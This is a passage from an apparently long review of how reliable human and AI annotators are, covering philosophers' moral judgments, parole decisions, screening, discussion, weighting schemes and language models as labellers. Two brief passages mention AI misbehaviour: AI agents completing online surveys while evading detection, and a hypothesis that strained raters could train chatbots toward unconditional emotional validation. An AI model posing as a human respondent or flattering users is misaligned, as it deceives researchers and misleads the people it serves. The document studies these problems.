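She also suggests, more usefully for annotation, that experts could have the same reactions as everyone else but use them better. The philosopher John Rawls advised building moral theories only on "considered judgments", which exclude verdicts that a person gives hesitantly or does not hold for long. Philosophers writing articles can drop cases they feel unsure about, but they can't do this when a labelling form requires an answer to every item, so the company loses some of the expertise it is paying for.

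### Where philosophers resisted, and where a bias vanished

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, tested a different irrelevant factor, whether a story is about "you" or someone else. In their first case, a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot and offers to spare the rest if a visiting botanist kills one of them. Among 40 undergraduates, 19% thought they themselves would be obliged to shoot, while 53% thought a man called Jim would be. The difference was reversed among 62 philosophers at a conference, at 36% for themselves and 9% for Jim. Among another 49 philosophers, who judged the switch case, 89% said they could permissibly divert the trolley and 64% said a man called John could.

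The reversal comes from a small sample. Only about 30 philosophers read each version of the botanist's story, so the gap of 27 points amounts to about eight people. Horvath and Wiegmann's much larger experiment, reported in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later found no clear effect of this kind in philosophers or lay people. Another team had already tried and failed to reproduce the reversal. Like the effect of a bitter drink on moral severity, it is best not used as evidence against anyone's judgment.

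The same experiment offers the best evidence that ethicists have an advantage. Horvath and Wiegmann tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and lay people. In one scenario, Carl can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Some participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". For others, the sentence ended with the fisherman being killed. The wording clearly changed lay people's answers but had no significant effect on the philosophers'. The disease problem's wording did affect philosophers, though less than lay people. Across all five scenarios, the wording affected both groups, and the somewhat larger effect on lay people could have been due to chance.

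After a reader asked about the number of tests, one of the researchers conceded that the philosophers' advantage in the shark case would not remain statistically significant after correcting for it, though the advantage in the disease problem would. The disease result conflicts with Schwitzgebel and Cushman's finding that philosophers were as susceptible to the wording of that problem as the comparison group. The choice of comparison group may explain the conflict, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared philosophers with other highly educated academics, while Horvath and Wiegmann compared them with lay people. If the advantage comes from a long education, a developer would gain as much from hiring physicists as from hiring ethicists.

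Philosophers can also be more easily influenced than lay people. In a 2020 experiment that Horvath describes, ethicists and lay people chose between pushing a man onto the track and doing nothing, either before or after seeing a version with four more options. The extra options significantly changed the ethicists' view of the original two, but not the lay people's. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that nobody can predict without experiments which influences philosophers will resist. A team that wants annotators unaffected by a particular wording would have to test them on that wording.

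### Specialists who label text

Most experts who label data have narrower and more practical knowledge than a moral philosopher. They know, for instance, the history of a slur or the legal definition of a threat. Hettiachchi and colleagues compared the labels of 109 crowd workers with those of experts. Two of the researchers had gone through 14,000 tweets aimed at women in public life, and a third, who specialises in discrimination and media law, had reviewed their labels and settled the conflicts. The final set had 140 tweets, 50 of which the experts had marked as hate speech.

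Workers spent about 14 seconds on a tweet and matched the experts 64% of the time when they only had to say whether it was hate speech. Calling every tweet harmless would have matched the experts just as often, since the experts judged 90 of the 140 tweets harmless. The workers also agreed little with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement coefficient interpreted much like kappa) of about 0.15. They did worse when they had to choose among five kinds of hate speech, even though they could read a definition and two examples of each. Workers gave 38 labels to tweets that the experts had classed as a threat or violent abuse, and only 9 of those labels matched.

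Some of this gap must come from the experts' greater knowledge and care. But the experts also had an advantage because the categories drew on a theory of sex-based vilification by de Silva, one of the paper's authors. Workers used their own definitions. Several of those interviewed, all based in the United States, appealed to free speech, and one said that earlier tasks had taught her to reserve the label for calls to violence. Left-leaning workers also matched the experts more often, on 70% of tweets, compared with 63% for right-leaning workers and 58% for centrists. Hettiachchi and colleagues call this measure accuracy, but they acknowledge that expert labels are not the truth about hate speech. The same pattern could appear if the experts themselves leaned left.

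#### Experts find more

*The Moralization Corpus* (2025) compares annotators with different amounts of experience at identifying moralizing, in which a writer invokes moral values to press a demand. Five people labelled the same texts. Three were experts (the project's leader and two doctoral researchers with more than a year on the project), and two were student assistants with a few months on it. The students found moralizing in 23% to 24% of the texts, while the experts found it in 38% on average. The experts also agreed with one another more than the students did.

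Experienced readers may notice moral appeals that beginners overlook, and *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) offers some evidence for this. It compares AI models with human annotators on whether posts contain moral content, and the models found more. An independent specialist then checked a selection of posts where the models had found far more than the annotators, and agreed with the models in most cases. However, this selection can only reveal what annotators missed. Showing who was better overall would also require a sample of posts where people saw moral content and the models did not.

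People who spend two years studying moralizing may also start to see it where it isn't. The two papers disagree about whether models' labels are closer to the experts'. In *The Moralization Corpus*, they were closer to the students'. Specialists can also miss problems, as when the raters trained in safety policy passed many images that the diverse DIVE pool flagged as biased.

In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' control over their own decisions, 468 Prolific workers rated 900 replies. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32 between one worker and the average of the others, and 0.58 between the workers' average and OpenAI's o3, a model now well out of date. When the researchers examined disagreements between o3 and the workers, they tended to side with o3, and suggested that the workers had lacked knowledge of the subject or had spent too little time.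 That is plausible, but the researchers had also written the material that o3 judged by, so an annotator that applied their criteria faithfully would look like an expert to them.

#### Agreement on facts and on importance

Experts agree more often on some questions than on others. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed comments that human and AI reviewers had made on papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two scientists independently assessed each of 908 comments. They agreed 86% of the time on whether the comment was correct and 60% of the time on how significant it was, which they rated on a three-level scale.

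The first result looks much worse when measured by kappa, which is 0.28. The two figures imply that each scientist judged nearly 90% of the comments to be correct, and two people answering at random at that rate would already agree about 80% of the time. Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that is also valid but estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.82 for the same answers. The scientists agreed about most comments, but their answers give much less evidence that experts can identify the few incorrect ones. Anyone comparing experts with crowdworkers on kappa alone should first check how often each group uses each label.

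Reviewing science differs from moral judgment, but *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) finds a similar split within everyday moral dilemmas. Three annotators labelled the same 100 dilemmas. Their kappa was 0.92 on what would benefit the person described and 0.71 on that person's status, but between 0.32 and 0.36 on which action was preferable, where pairs of annotators agreed on roughly two-thirds of the dilemmas. They had a description of the consequences when they chose. An expert who knew more about the consequences would have helped with the question of benefit, on which the annotators already agreed.

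#### Agreement that comes from the same training

Experts may agree because they had the same training. Suppose a hospital teaches its staff that any chatbot reply naming a dose is harmful unless it tells the user to see a doctor. Ten of its nurses will agree almost perfectly that a reply giving the correct dose of a common painkiller without that advice is harmful. If the rule is too strict for that case, their agreement reflects a shared bias, and hiring ten more nurses from the same hospital would make the label look more reliable without correcting it.

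Comparing experts from different schools is a better test. Horvath describes a study of how people understand proper names, in which several groups of language experts from philosophy and linguistics disagreed significantly with one another. Panels of American and Australian lawyers would probably disagree about hate speech in the same way, with members of each panel agreeing among themselves because they follow their own country's law. In *The Moralization Corpus*, the annotators who had worked together longest were the most consistent. Their agreement shows that they had come to apply the definition in the same way, which a project needs, but equally experienced outsiders might have applied it differently.

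### Parole decisions before and after lunch

The philosophers and specialists judged cases on a screen, and their judgments did not affect the people described. Court records show what trained people decide when the consequences are real, and they can cover far more decisions than a laboratory study could.

The most famous example is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso. According to Columbia Business School (2011), where Levav taught, the team examined more than 1,000 parole decisions by eight experienced Israeli judges on 50 days over ten months. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session. The rate fell gradually to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers cautiously suggested that making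 repeated decisions had worn the judges down.

A fall of that size is hard to reconcile with the laboratory experiments, in which haste and tiredness barely changed the average verdict. The graph also exaggerates part of the fall. According to a footnote to National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch*, sessions varied in length, so the last points rest on few cases, and on most days the rate did not drop all the way to zero.

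The more serious objection concerns the order of the cases. As Priceonomics reports, Keren Weinshall-Margel, a researcher for Israel's courts, and John Shapard, who worked at the US Federal Judicial Center, argued that the pattern has a more mundane cause. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before taking a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who seldom win parole, tended to come last. To see how much this could matter, suppose that prisoners with a lawyer win 70% of the time and those without one win 10%, whatever the hour. If nine in ten prisoners have a lawyer at the start of a session and one in ten at the end, the success rate falls from

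0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 10% = 64%

to

0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 10% = 16%

without any judge getting tired. These shares are invented, and Danziger and colleagues published a reply that defended their result. But the example shows why a record of decisions cannot by itself separate the state of the judge from the kind of case that reaches the judge at that hour.

Glöckner (2023) used a simulation to show that judges who plan their time sensibly would produce much of the decline. Rulings in a prisoner's favour take longer than refusals. A judge with ten minutes left before lunch might have a thick file that will take fifteen minutes and probably end in parole, and a thin one that will take five and probably end in refusal. To have lunch on time, the judge takes the thin file or stops early. The last ruling before a break is then nearly always a refusal, even if the timing changes no prisoner's verdict.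 The simulation shows that the record would look much the same if hunger and fatigue had no influence, but it does not prove that they had none.

Researchers can avoid this problem if the irrelevant factor falls on a date unrelated to the cases. In *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers*, Cho, Barnes and Guanara (2017) used the Monday after the clocks go forward, when many Americans have slept less than usual, and reported that federal judges gave sentences about 5% longer on those Mondays than on others. Nobody schedules the worst offenders for that day, so the order of cases is not a concern. However, in a published comment, Spamann (2018) showed that the result depended on how the team had transformed the sentence lengths and which sentences they had excluded, and that from 2004 to 2016 sentences on those Mondays were on average shorter. A large archive can be analysed in many reasonable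 ways, some of which will show an effect by chance.

An annotation company can test whether its people judge differently when tired more easily than a court can, because it can shuffle the items. If every annotator gets cases in a random order, the items at the end of a shift will be no harder on average than those at the start, so any drift in the labels must come from the annotators. The log of Setswana tweets would have been easier to interpret with this design. But the design fails if annotators skip long items as the shift runs out, and many workers in the union's survey skipped items under time limits. Their last labels would then differ from their first because the items were different, as with the judge's last ruling before lunch.

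### What an expert has had the chance to learn

Horvath attributes the philosophers' results to a lack of feedback on their verdicts, because feedback is how people become experts at anything. Chess players, for example, judge thousands of positions and soon find out from a stronger player or a computer whether they were right. Until psychologists began to run these experiments, hardly anyone had told philosophers that the order of cases might be affecting their answers.

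The same reasoning predicts where other experts should be reliable. A specialist can look up what a slur means, which doses are dangerous or what the law counts as a threat, and colleagues will correct her if she gets it wrong. Expertise should therefore narrow the gap in information, and the scientists' high agreement about whether comments were correct fits this. Expertise also supplies distinctions that take years to draw, and the MTurk workers who could not tell threats from other abuse lacked them. Parole judges get more one-sided feedback. They may learn that someone they released has committed another crime, but they cannot find out that they kept a prisoner in wrongly, so experience could teach them to be too strict.

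Experts may also pay closer attention, though it is hard to separate the effect of their training from that of their working conditions. In the 2015 experiment, academics given no special instructions spent a median of 49 seconds on their first trolley case, while many answers in the kidney studies took only a few seconds. But the philosophers' comparison group had no training in ethics, and they had all volunteered after an email rather than accepting a paid task. A specialist on a ten-minute timer may read no more carefully than anyone else under the same timer.

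Expertise seems to improve impartiality and consistency least. The law students who took sides over a motorcycle accident had learned to argue from evidence, but still thought their own client deserved more. Horvath adds that people readily see biases in others but resist the idea that they share them, even after someone explains the bias to them. A qualification could make this worse if it leaves an expert surer of her verdict. It can also remove the usual check on her, because a company that treats her labels as the gold standard will record every disagreement with them as someone else's error.

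## Trials of correction: screening, more time, discussion and statistical adjustment

A developer who keeps ordinary annotators can try to improve their labels by screening out careless people, by giving the rest more time, more facts or a chance to talk to each other, or by correcting the finished labels statistically. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on factual tasks and opinion surveys, where improvement is easier to measure than in moral verdicts.

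### Screening

CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers recruit people on MTurk, began vetting workers' accounts in 2020. It checks for automated programs and tests attention and basic English, for instance by asking which of four words is most similar to "apologize". By 2022 it had approved about 60,000 of some 95,000 accounts. In *Assessing the Efficacy of a Participant-Vetting Procedure to Improve Data-Quality*, Rivera, Wilkowski and colleagues (2022) gave the same questionnaires on political and moral attitudes to an open sample of workers and two samples of pre-approved workers.

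| | Open, June 2020 | Pre-approved, July 2020 | Pre-approved, August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 274 | 306 | 300 |
| Average correlation between oppositely worded statements | +0.54 | −0.43 | −0.56 |
| Lowest reliability of a questionnaire with such statements | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Men | 70% | 47% | 43% |

Someone who agrees with a statement should tend to disagree with its opposite, so the two answers should be negatively correlated. In the open sample the correlation was positive on all eight measures, apparently because many people clicked on the same side of the scale regardless of the statement. Reliability here means Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people's answers to related statements are consistent.

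The problem did not show up in questionnaires whose statements were all worded in the same direction. On one about moral purity, the open sample even had higher reliability, at 0.86 compared with 0.74 and 0.73, because giving the same answer every time looks like consistency. Many labelling tasks also ask every question in one direction, such as whether a reply is harmful. Reversing some of the questions would reveal people who always click the same button.

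The three samples were collected at different times, and some of the researchers work for CloudResearch, although others analysed the data. Neither fact is likely to explain a correlation that changed sign on every measure. The open sample was mostly male and leaned conservative, and 45% of its members said they were Black, while the approved samples were mostly white and leaned liberal. Careless people may also have given false answers about themselves, so it is harder to tell whom the vetting removed. Rivera and colleagues say that the effect of vetting on who ends up in a sample is unknown. Rettig and Blom (2024) report that attention varies with age, gender and education, so removing inattentive people is likely to bias the remaining sample.

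Some careless people also get through screening. Blatte and Schaffner (2026), in *Surviving the screens*, examined a large American election survey after the polling firm YouGov had removed people who rushed or gave too many identical answers. In 2020, 5% of those left supported both a 10% increase and a 10% cut in police numbers. Someone clicking at random would support both only a quarter of the time, so the true share of inattentive people is probably higher than 5%.

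Careless respondents distort results most in small groups. Of the 839 people in the 2022 survey who said they were transgender, 29% contradicted themselves at least once, about three times the rate in the full sample. Some had presumably ticked that box by mistake. A safety dataset that compares annotators by background has the same weakness, because a few people who click at random can make up a large part of a small group.

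Many teams also remove annotators whose labels look unusual. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three such filters on two datasets in which other checks had already identified careless annotators. One was DICES-350, in which 123 people rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety and the checks identified 19 of the raters as careless. On this dataset, the filters worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4% of annotators, at most five people. Removing more than about 5% moved the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators. On the other dataset, a survey of MTurk workers, no filter sorted people more accurately than keeping everyone.

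Most careless annotators were statistically indistinguishable from everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. The filters were instead based on the assumption that careless people answer at random. Suppose the majority calls 80 of 100 replies safe. Someone who clicks "safe" every time matches the majority on 80. A careful annotator who flags the other 20, plus 30 that the majority called safe, matches it on only 70, so a filter based on agreement would remove her first.

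Screening now has to catch AI agents as well. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports Westwood's finding that agents can complete online surveys while evading nearly all existing detection methods. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a more reassuring test, in which Prolific's checker flagged all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and none of the 124 completed by people. The study's lead author works for Prolific, and the test covered only five AI systems.

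### More time and a second look

Extra time could help with attention, and with information if annotators use it to look things up, but the evidence on moral cases is not encouraging. Slower answers in the kidney studies were no more stable than quick ones, and a forced delay did not stop the order of the cases from influencing philosophers' judgments.

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, mainly studied discussion, but one control group tested the effect of a second look. MTurk workers read sentences and decided whether each one said that a certain person had lived or died in a certain place. About two hours later, 24 of them reconsidered their answers without hearing anyone else's view. Their accuracy did not measurably improve, but with so few people, the study could have detected only a large gain.

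Warning people that they have contradicted themselves may not help either. In their 2021 survey, Blatte and Schaffner showed some respondents their contradictory answers about the police and asked whether they had meant them. About 47% said no. A few pages later, 33% of those who had seen the warning contradicted themselves about abortion, compared with 35% of those who had not seen it.

Nobody in these trials had anything to look up, so the results say little about a rater who has to check medical advice.

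### Discussion between annotators

In Schaekermann and colleagues' main experiment, 316 workers labelled either the sentences about people and places or Amazon reviews that might be sarcastic. The researchers then formed groups of three, each with one dissenter. The members explained their answers in two rounds of typed discussion, then each privately chose a final label or called the case "irresolvable".

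Discussion made individual workers more accurate on the 25 sentences with a known answer. Another 26 workers who learned that others disagreed, but could not talk to them, did not improve. The reasons people exchanged seem to have mattered more than knowing that others disagreed. *Cicero* (2019) reports a similar result for the same kind of task. Live discussion raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier systems that showed workers only general justifications.

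Schaekermann and colleagues do not give the overall share of cases resolved, but they do report how the likelihood of agreement varied with the cause of the dispute. When everyone in a group attributed the dispute to personal preference, the odds of agreement were about a ninth of the odds when nobody did. Vague definitions and contradictory evidence also made agreement less likely. Workers named these causes after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree on it. Even so, the results suggest that agreement may be harder to reach in moral cases, where people often disagree about values or definitions. Among resolved cases, groups were more likely to reach the right answer when they blamed missing context, which suggests that discussion works best when people disagree because they lack information.

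#### Persuaded or worn down?

People can also agree because they want the argument to end. Schaekermann and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping final answers private until everyone had chosen and by letting workers declare a case irresolvable. But they also gave a lone dissenter a reason to join the other two by offering 50 cents, half the pay for an entire stage, for each case in which the whole group chose the experts' answer.

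The researchers conclude that their method discouraged people from blindly following the majority, because groups split two against one adopted the majority's view about half the time. But the other half includes groups that never reached agreement. If 50 groups in 100 adopted the majority's view, 45 stayed split and 5 adopted the dissenter's view, the test would give the same result, even though the majority had prevailed in ten of every eleven groups that agreed.

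Groups were also more likely to agree when one member wrote much more than another. The talkative members may have worn the others down, as some of Google's raters described. But the answers these groups agreed on were also more likely to be right, so sometimes the talkative member may have known the answer and explained it. Moral cases have no answer key, so a developer would struggle to tell which had happened.

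### Finding out why annotators disagree

Discussion wastes money if two annotators disagree only because one misread the instructions. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for such mistakes among people who labelled the DICES conversations. They fitted a set of simple rules to each person's labels, such as calling a conversation unsafe if it contains a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. They then compared these rules with those fitted to safety experts' labels.

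Some annotators had marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user wrote, though the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions should fix that. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting a harmful claim. The experts had passed these replies, but the safety policy is unclear on whether changing the subject is enough, so someone has to decide. Oesterling and colleagues seem to have included the 19 annotators whom earlier checks had flagged as careless, so some of the odder rules may describe clicking habits rather than opinions.

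*Judgment Sieve* (2023) proposes a way to choose between giving annotators more context and having them discuss a case. Each annotator marks the whole range of ratings she would accept. If two people both mark 2 to 8 on a ten-point scale, the case is ambiguous and they probably need more context. If one marks 1 to 3 and the other 7 to 9, they disagree and each is fairly sure, so they discuss the case and write a guideline for similar ones.

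Future annotators then follow the guideline, which should make their labels more alike. Under the discussion instructions, however, any guideline is acceptable as long as it settles what to do. That is sensible for the training example, which was defining how big a circle is, but in a moral dispute it can turn the view of two or three workers into a rule for everyone else.

### What informed people would say

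The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, which provides information and discussion together. Organisers survey a random sample of the population. Participants then read balanced briefing papers, discuss them in small groups with a moderator, question experts who disagree, and take the survey again. The second survey estimates what the public would think if it had the time and the facts.

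The poll addresses gaps in information and attention, and hearing from people in other circumstances may make participants less partial. But it can't show which part of the programme changed their minds, and the organisers decide which facts to include. It is far too expensive for labelling thousands of replies. A developer could instead use a poll to settle a disputed rule, such as whether a chatbot may simply change the subject, and then have annotators apply it.

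Another political scientist, Scott Althaus, used a cheaper method that does not require informing anyone. A survey tests people's knowledge as well as asking their opinion, and the researcher fits a model such as

log-odds of approval = *a* + *b* × knowledge + *c* × background + *d* × knowledge × background

The last term lets knowledge affect, say, younger and older people differently. The researcher then sets everyone's knowledge to the highest level, leaves their background unchanged, and averages the predictions.

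For example, suppose that half of the annotators are young, and that one in five in each age group knows a lot about transplants. 50% of well-informed young people and 70% of other young people approve of a rule for sharing out kidneys. Among older people, the figures are 35% and 40%. Overall approval is 52.5%. If everybody answered like the well-informed people of their own age, approval would be 42.5%, and the majority would oppose the rule.

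This assumes that the others would come to think like their well-informed peers if they learned the same things, which could easily be false. People who know a lot about transplants may have learned it because a relative needed one, and their opinion may come more from that experience, or from their stake in the matter, than from the facts. Asking more background questions helps only if they are the right ones. Martin Gilens, who also studies public opinion, argued that tests of general political knowledge miss the facts that bear on a particular policy, and he gave such facts to randomly chosen people to see whether their views changed. Random assignment avoids the assumption, as it did in the experiment on merging two schools, but the researcher has to know which facts are missing.

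### Weighting annotators by reliability

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how reliable each annotator is when nobody knows the right answers. In a simple version, it starts with the majority label for every item and counts how often each annotator matches it. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to annotators who matched more often, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. The full version estimates separate error rates for each type of item, so it can identify someone who misses harmful replies but rarely flags safe ones. MACE, a later related method that Fleisig and colleagues also tested, assumes that each label is either the correct answer or spam.

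The method works well when annotators make mistakes independently, because a careless annotator then disagrees with the others unpredictably and loses influence. It goes wrong when several annotators make the same mistake.

Suppose five annotators label 100 replies, 20 of which contain a coded insult that only two of the five recognise. These two label all 100 correctly. The other three miss the 20 insults and each mislabel a different five of the remaining replies. The majority label for the insulting replies is therefore "acceptable", so the two perfect annotators match the majority on only 80 replies and seem to be 80% accurate. The other three each match it on 95, although they label only 75 correctly.

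An annotator with an estimated accuracy of 95% contributes odds of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, in favour of her answer, and one at 80% contributes 4 to 1. If both labels were equally likely to begin with, the odds that an insulting reply is acceptable are now

19³ / 4² = 6,859 / 16 ≈ 429 to 1

If the method had treated all five as 90% accurate, the odds would have been 9³ / 9², or 9 to 1. Instead, it turned a narrow, mistaken majority into near certainty. This is a realistic danger because, as *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out, people with relevant personal experience are scarce on general platforms and tend to be outvoted.

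Estimating reliability from items with known answers would avoid the circularity, but all five annotators might score equally well on moral cases easy enough to have an undisputed answer. *ARTICLE* (2024) suggests judging annotators by their consistency with themselves rather than their agreement with the majority. That would protect the two who recognise the insults, but also anyone with a consistent prejudice. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding rules learned from underrepresented groups to those learned from the majority, so that a program flags whatever any group finds harmful. The added rules can only make a program stricter, so they would not help a minority who rightly think that the majority flags too much.

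### Reweighting by background

Reweighting is simpler. Suppose 70% of annotators are under 40 and 60% of them approve of an act, while 30% of the older annotators approve. Raw approval is

0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 30% = 51%

If only 45% of the population is under 40, the weighted figure is

0.45 × 60% + 0.55 × 30% = 43.5%

and the majority now disapproves. Each younger annotator counts as 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64 of a person, and each older one as 0.55/0.30, or about 1.83. The uneven weights make the result less precise, so 100 annotators are worth about 77 in an unweighted sample.

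With only five annotators per item, the method would fail for about one item in six (0.7⁵), because none of the five would be an older annotator whose judgment could be weighted. The method also needs records of who the annotators are. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of datasets in which people rate arguments, found that crowdworkers' social backgrounds were available for only eight of the datasets. Finally, the method assumes that older people who label texts online judge like older people who do not.

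Weighting can also give careless respondents more influence. In the 2020 election survey, people who contradicted themselves on both the police and abortion had an average weight of 1.38, compared with 0.98 for those who never did, because the inconsistent respondents more often belonged to groups that pollsters find hard to reach. A team that reweights should first check attention within each group.

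Even when everything works, the flip in the example is an improvement only if the older annotators are right about the act.

### Language models as annotators

Many developers now use language models for some of the labelling. A developer can show a model each item in a fresh session, so no item comes at the end of a long shift, and the model doesn't depend on the work for income. Oesterling and colleagues cite earlier findings that models disagree less than people do on safety tasks.

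Language models still disagree a good deal when they label the same items. Oesterling and colleagues took chatbot replies about drugs, weapons and banned substances from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, and had five models label them. Every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items, even when both came from the same developer. If each item has one right answer, two models that disagree on 15% of items must have an average error rate of at least 7.5%. The five models were versions of GPT-4o and Qwen, all well out of date, and newer models may agree more.

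Closer agreement would be weak evidence that the labels are right, because models learn from overlapping text, and often from human labels, and can pick up the same bias. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, reports that filters based on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, disproportionately removed LGBTQ+ people and older women from image datasets. Such a model does not tire as human annotators do, but it applies its bias to every item.

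*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test for when a model can replace human annotators. For subjective tasks such as labelling hate speech, it suggests giving extra weight to items that even one annotator flagged as a problem. Otherwise, a model could pass by reproducing the majority's labels, even if it missed coded insults that only two in five annotators recognised.

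## Which gaps no correction can close or even measure

A company could hire a thousand annotators, screen them, give them enough time and all the recorded facts, and still get many cases wrong without anything in its data showing the errors. The reasons follow from the four-part model, in which a label is the sum of an ideal verdict, a shared bias, a personal bias and occasion noise.

### What averaging leaves behind

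Suppose that personal bias and occasion noise together have a standard deviation of 1 on some rating scale, and that every annotator also shares a bias of 0.3. If the individual errors are independent, the typical (root-mean-square) error of an average over *n* annotators is

√(0.3² + 1²/*n*)

The error comes to 1.04 with one annotator, 0.45 with nine and 0.30 with 900. Going from nine annotators to 900 costs a hundred times as much and removes about a third of the error, and hiring more would not bring it below 0.30.

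*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) derives the same result for AI models that estimate quantities. Martynov et al. (2020), in *Human biases in body measurement estimation*, found the pattern in people too when they asked crowds to guess height and weight from pictures. About 30 guesses were enough to estimate the average error precisely, but the crowd's estimates were still too far off for practical use, and taking the median instead of the mean hardly helped. The researchers could detect this error because height and weight have true values to compare the guesses with.

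A majority vote can get worse as more annotators are added. If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of judging a case correctly, a majority of 101 will be right about 98% of the time. If a misleading detail lowers that chance to 40%, a majority of five will be right 32% of the time and a majority of 101 only 2%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that shared causes leave a permanent error in majority votes only if they can push the whole group below an even chance of being right. Otherwise, they only slow the vote's approach to the truth.

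Annotators may also share errors with some colleagues and not with others. People in one office have the same trainer and the same shifts, so their mistakes tend to coincide. If *r* is the correlation between any two annotators' errors, *n* annotators carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, 100 annotators count as about nine and 1,000 as about ten. Hiring from more offices would help with errors of this kind, but not with a bias that every office shares.

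In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models judged how one sentence bears on another, and together they were equivalent to about two independent judges. The paper defines error as disagreement with the majority of 100 human annotators, so its calculation misses any mistake that the models and the annotators shared. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise measures correlated errors on a set of items with trusted labels, and nobody has such a set for hard moral cases.

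### Strain that raters share

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that long exposure to distressing material, heavy workloads and poor support could bias many raters in the same direction, making them favour replies that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training chatbots on people's comparisons of replies. The proposal is so far a hypothesis with a formal model and no data.

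In the model, a fraction *f* of the labels come from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing the validating reply by *δ*:

observed preference = preference without strain + *f* × *δ*

If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, and strain makes a rater 15 percentage points more likely to choose one of two answers, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Correlation between the raters' errors doesn't change this three-point shift, but it makes the shift harder to detect, because 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, count as only about 48 independent raters.

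Training can enlarge a shift this small. A reward model that fits the new split exactly gives the validating reply an advantage of log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength *λ* for departing from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by *e* to the power 0.12/*λ*. For example, if *λ* is 0.1 and two replies were equally likely before this training, the favoured one ends up at 77% and the other at 23%.

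Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most evidence of strain comes from content moderators, and that little is known about people who compare replies. The experiments on tiredness and mood also give some reason to doubt that the shift would be large, although none kept people under strain for months. A company could check whether a rater's preference for validating replies grows as she sees more distressing material, but outsiders don't have the records. Developers usually test a reward model by comparing its scores with human choices they kept out of training. A biased model will pass this test if the same strained raters made those choices.

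### The same labels from a different ideal

In the earlier example about a lie, the ideal rating was 40 and the annotators shared a bias of 15 points. But those two numbers were stipulated, and others would have produced exactly the same label:

| Ideal verdict | Shared bias | Personal bias | Occasion noise | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +15 | −5 | +3 | 53 |
| 50 | +5 | −5 | +3 | 53 |
| 70 | −15 | −5 | +3 | 53 |

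In general, for any constant *c*,

label = (ideal verdict + *c*) + (shared bias − *c*) + personal bias + occasion noise

Changing *c* doesn't change any annotator's label on any occasion, so it doesn't change anything a researcher can calculate from the labels, including averages, kappa and response stability. A million more labels would fit every value of *c* equally well. The labels therefore can't show whether the annotators are too lenient about the lie, too strict or exactly right.

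The constant can also differ from case to case, so labels alone don't even establish which of two lies is worse. A researcher who assumes that annotators are equally lenient about all lies can work out how much worse one is than the other. That assumption may be reasonable for two similar lies, but it fails for the biases that matter most, such as a distaste for heavy patients, because they affect some cases and not others.

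Agreement between annotators does set an upper limit on their accuracy, though not a lower one. If two annotators are each right with probability *a*, and one being right makes it no less likely that the other is, both are right at least *a*² of the time. They agree whenever both are right, so *a* cannot exceed the square root of their rate of agreement. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a version of this for groups. If pairs in a large group agree on two-thirds of moral dilemmas, the group's average accuracy is at most about 82%.

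*JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels with AI judges, tracks two possible explanations for the judges' agreement as new judgments come in: that the label is correct, and that the judges share a bias. Such a method needs some assumption or evidence beyond the agreement itself to favour one explanation over the other.

The experiments in earlier sections found parts of the shared bias because they used an outside standard. Researchers who blame a foul smell for harsher verdicts assume that the smell has no bearing on whether an act is wrong, which hardly anyone would dispute. A pharmacist can check whether a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose. There is no comparable check for whether killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect, and any standard the researcher uses will be one side's moral view.

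### From a small improvement to full information

An experiment can show how far verdicts move when one condition improves by a certain amount, but not how far they would move if that condition were ideal. Even if a few more facts lower the average rating of the lie, complete facts might not lower it further, because the next fact could raise it again, as when the toddler who is offered coffee turns out to be playing tea party. In the experiment on merging two schools, the answers of people who had read one side's arguments gave no indication of how far the other side's would move them, and both sets of arguments together still fall far short of everything there is to know about the schools.

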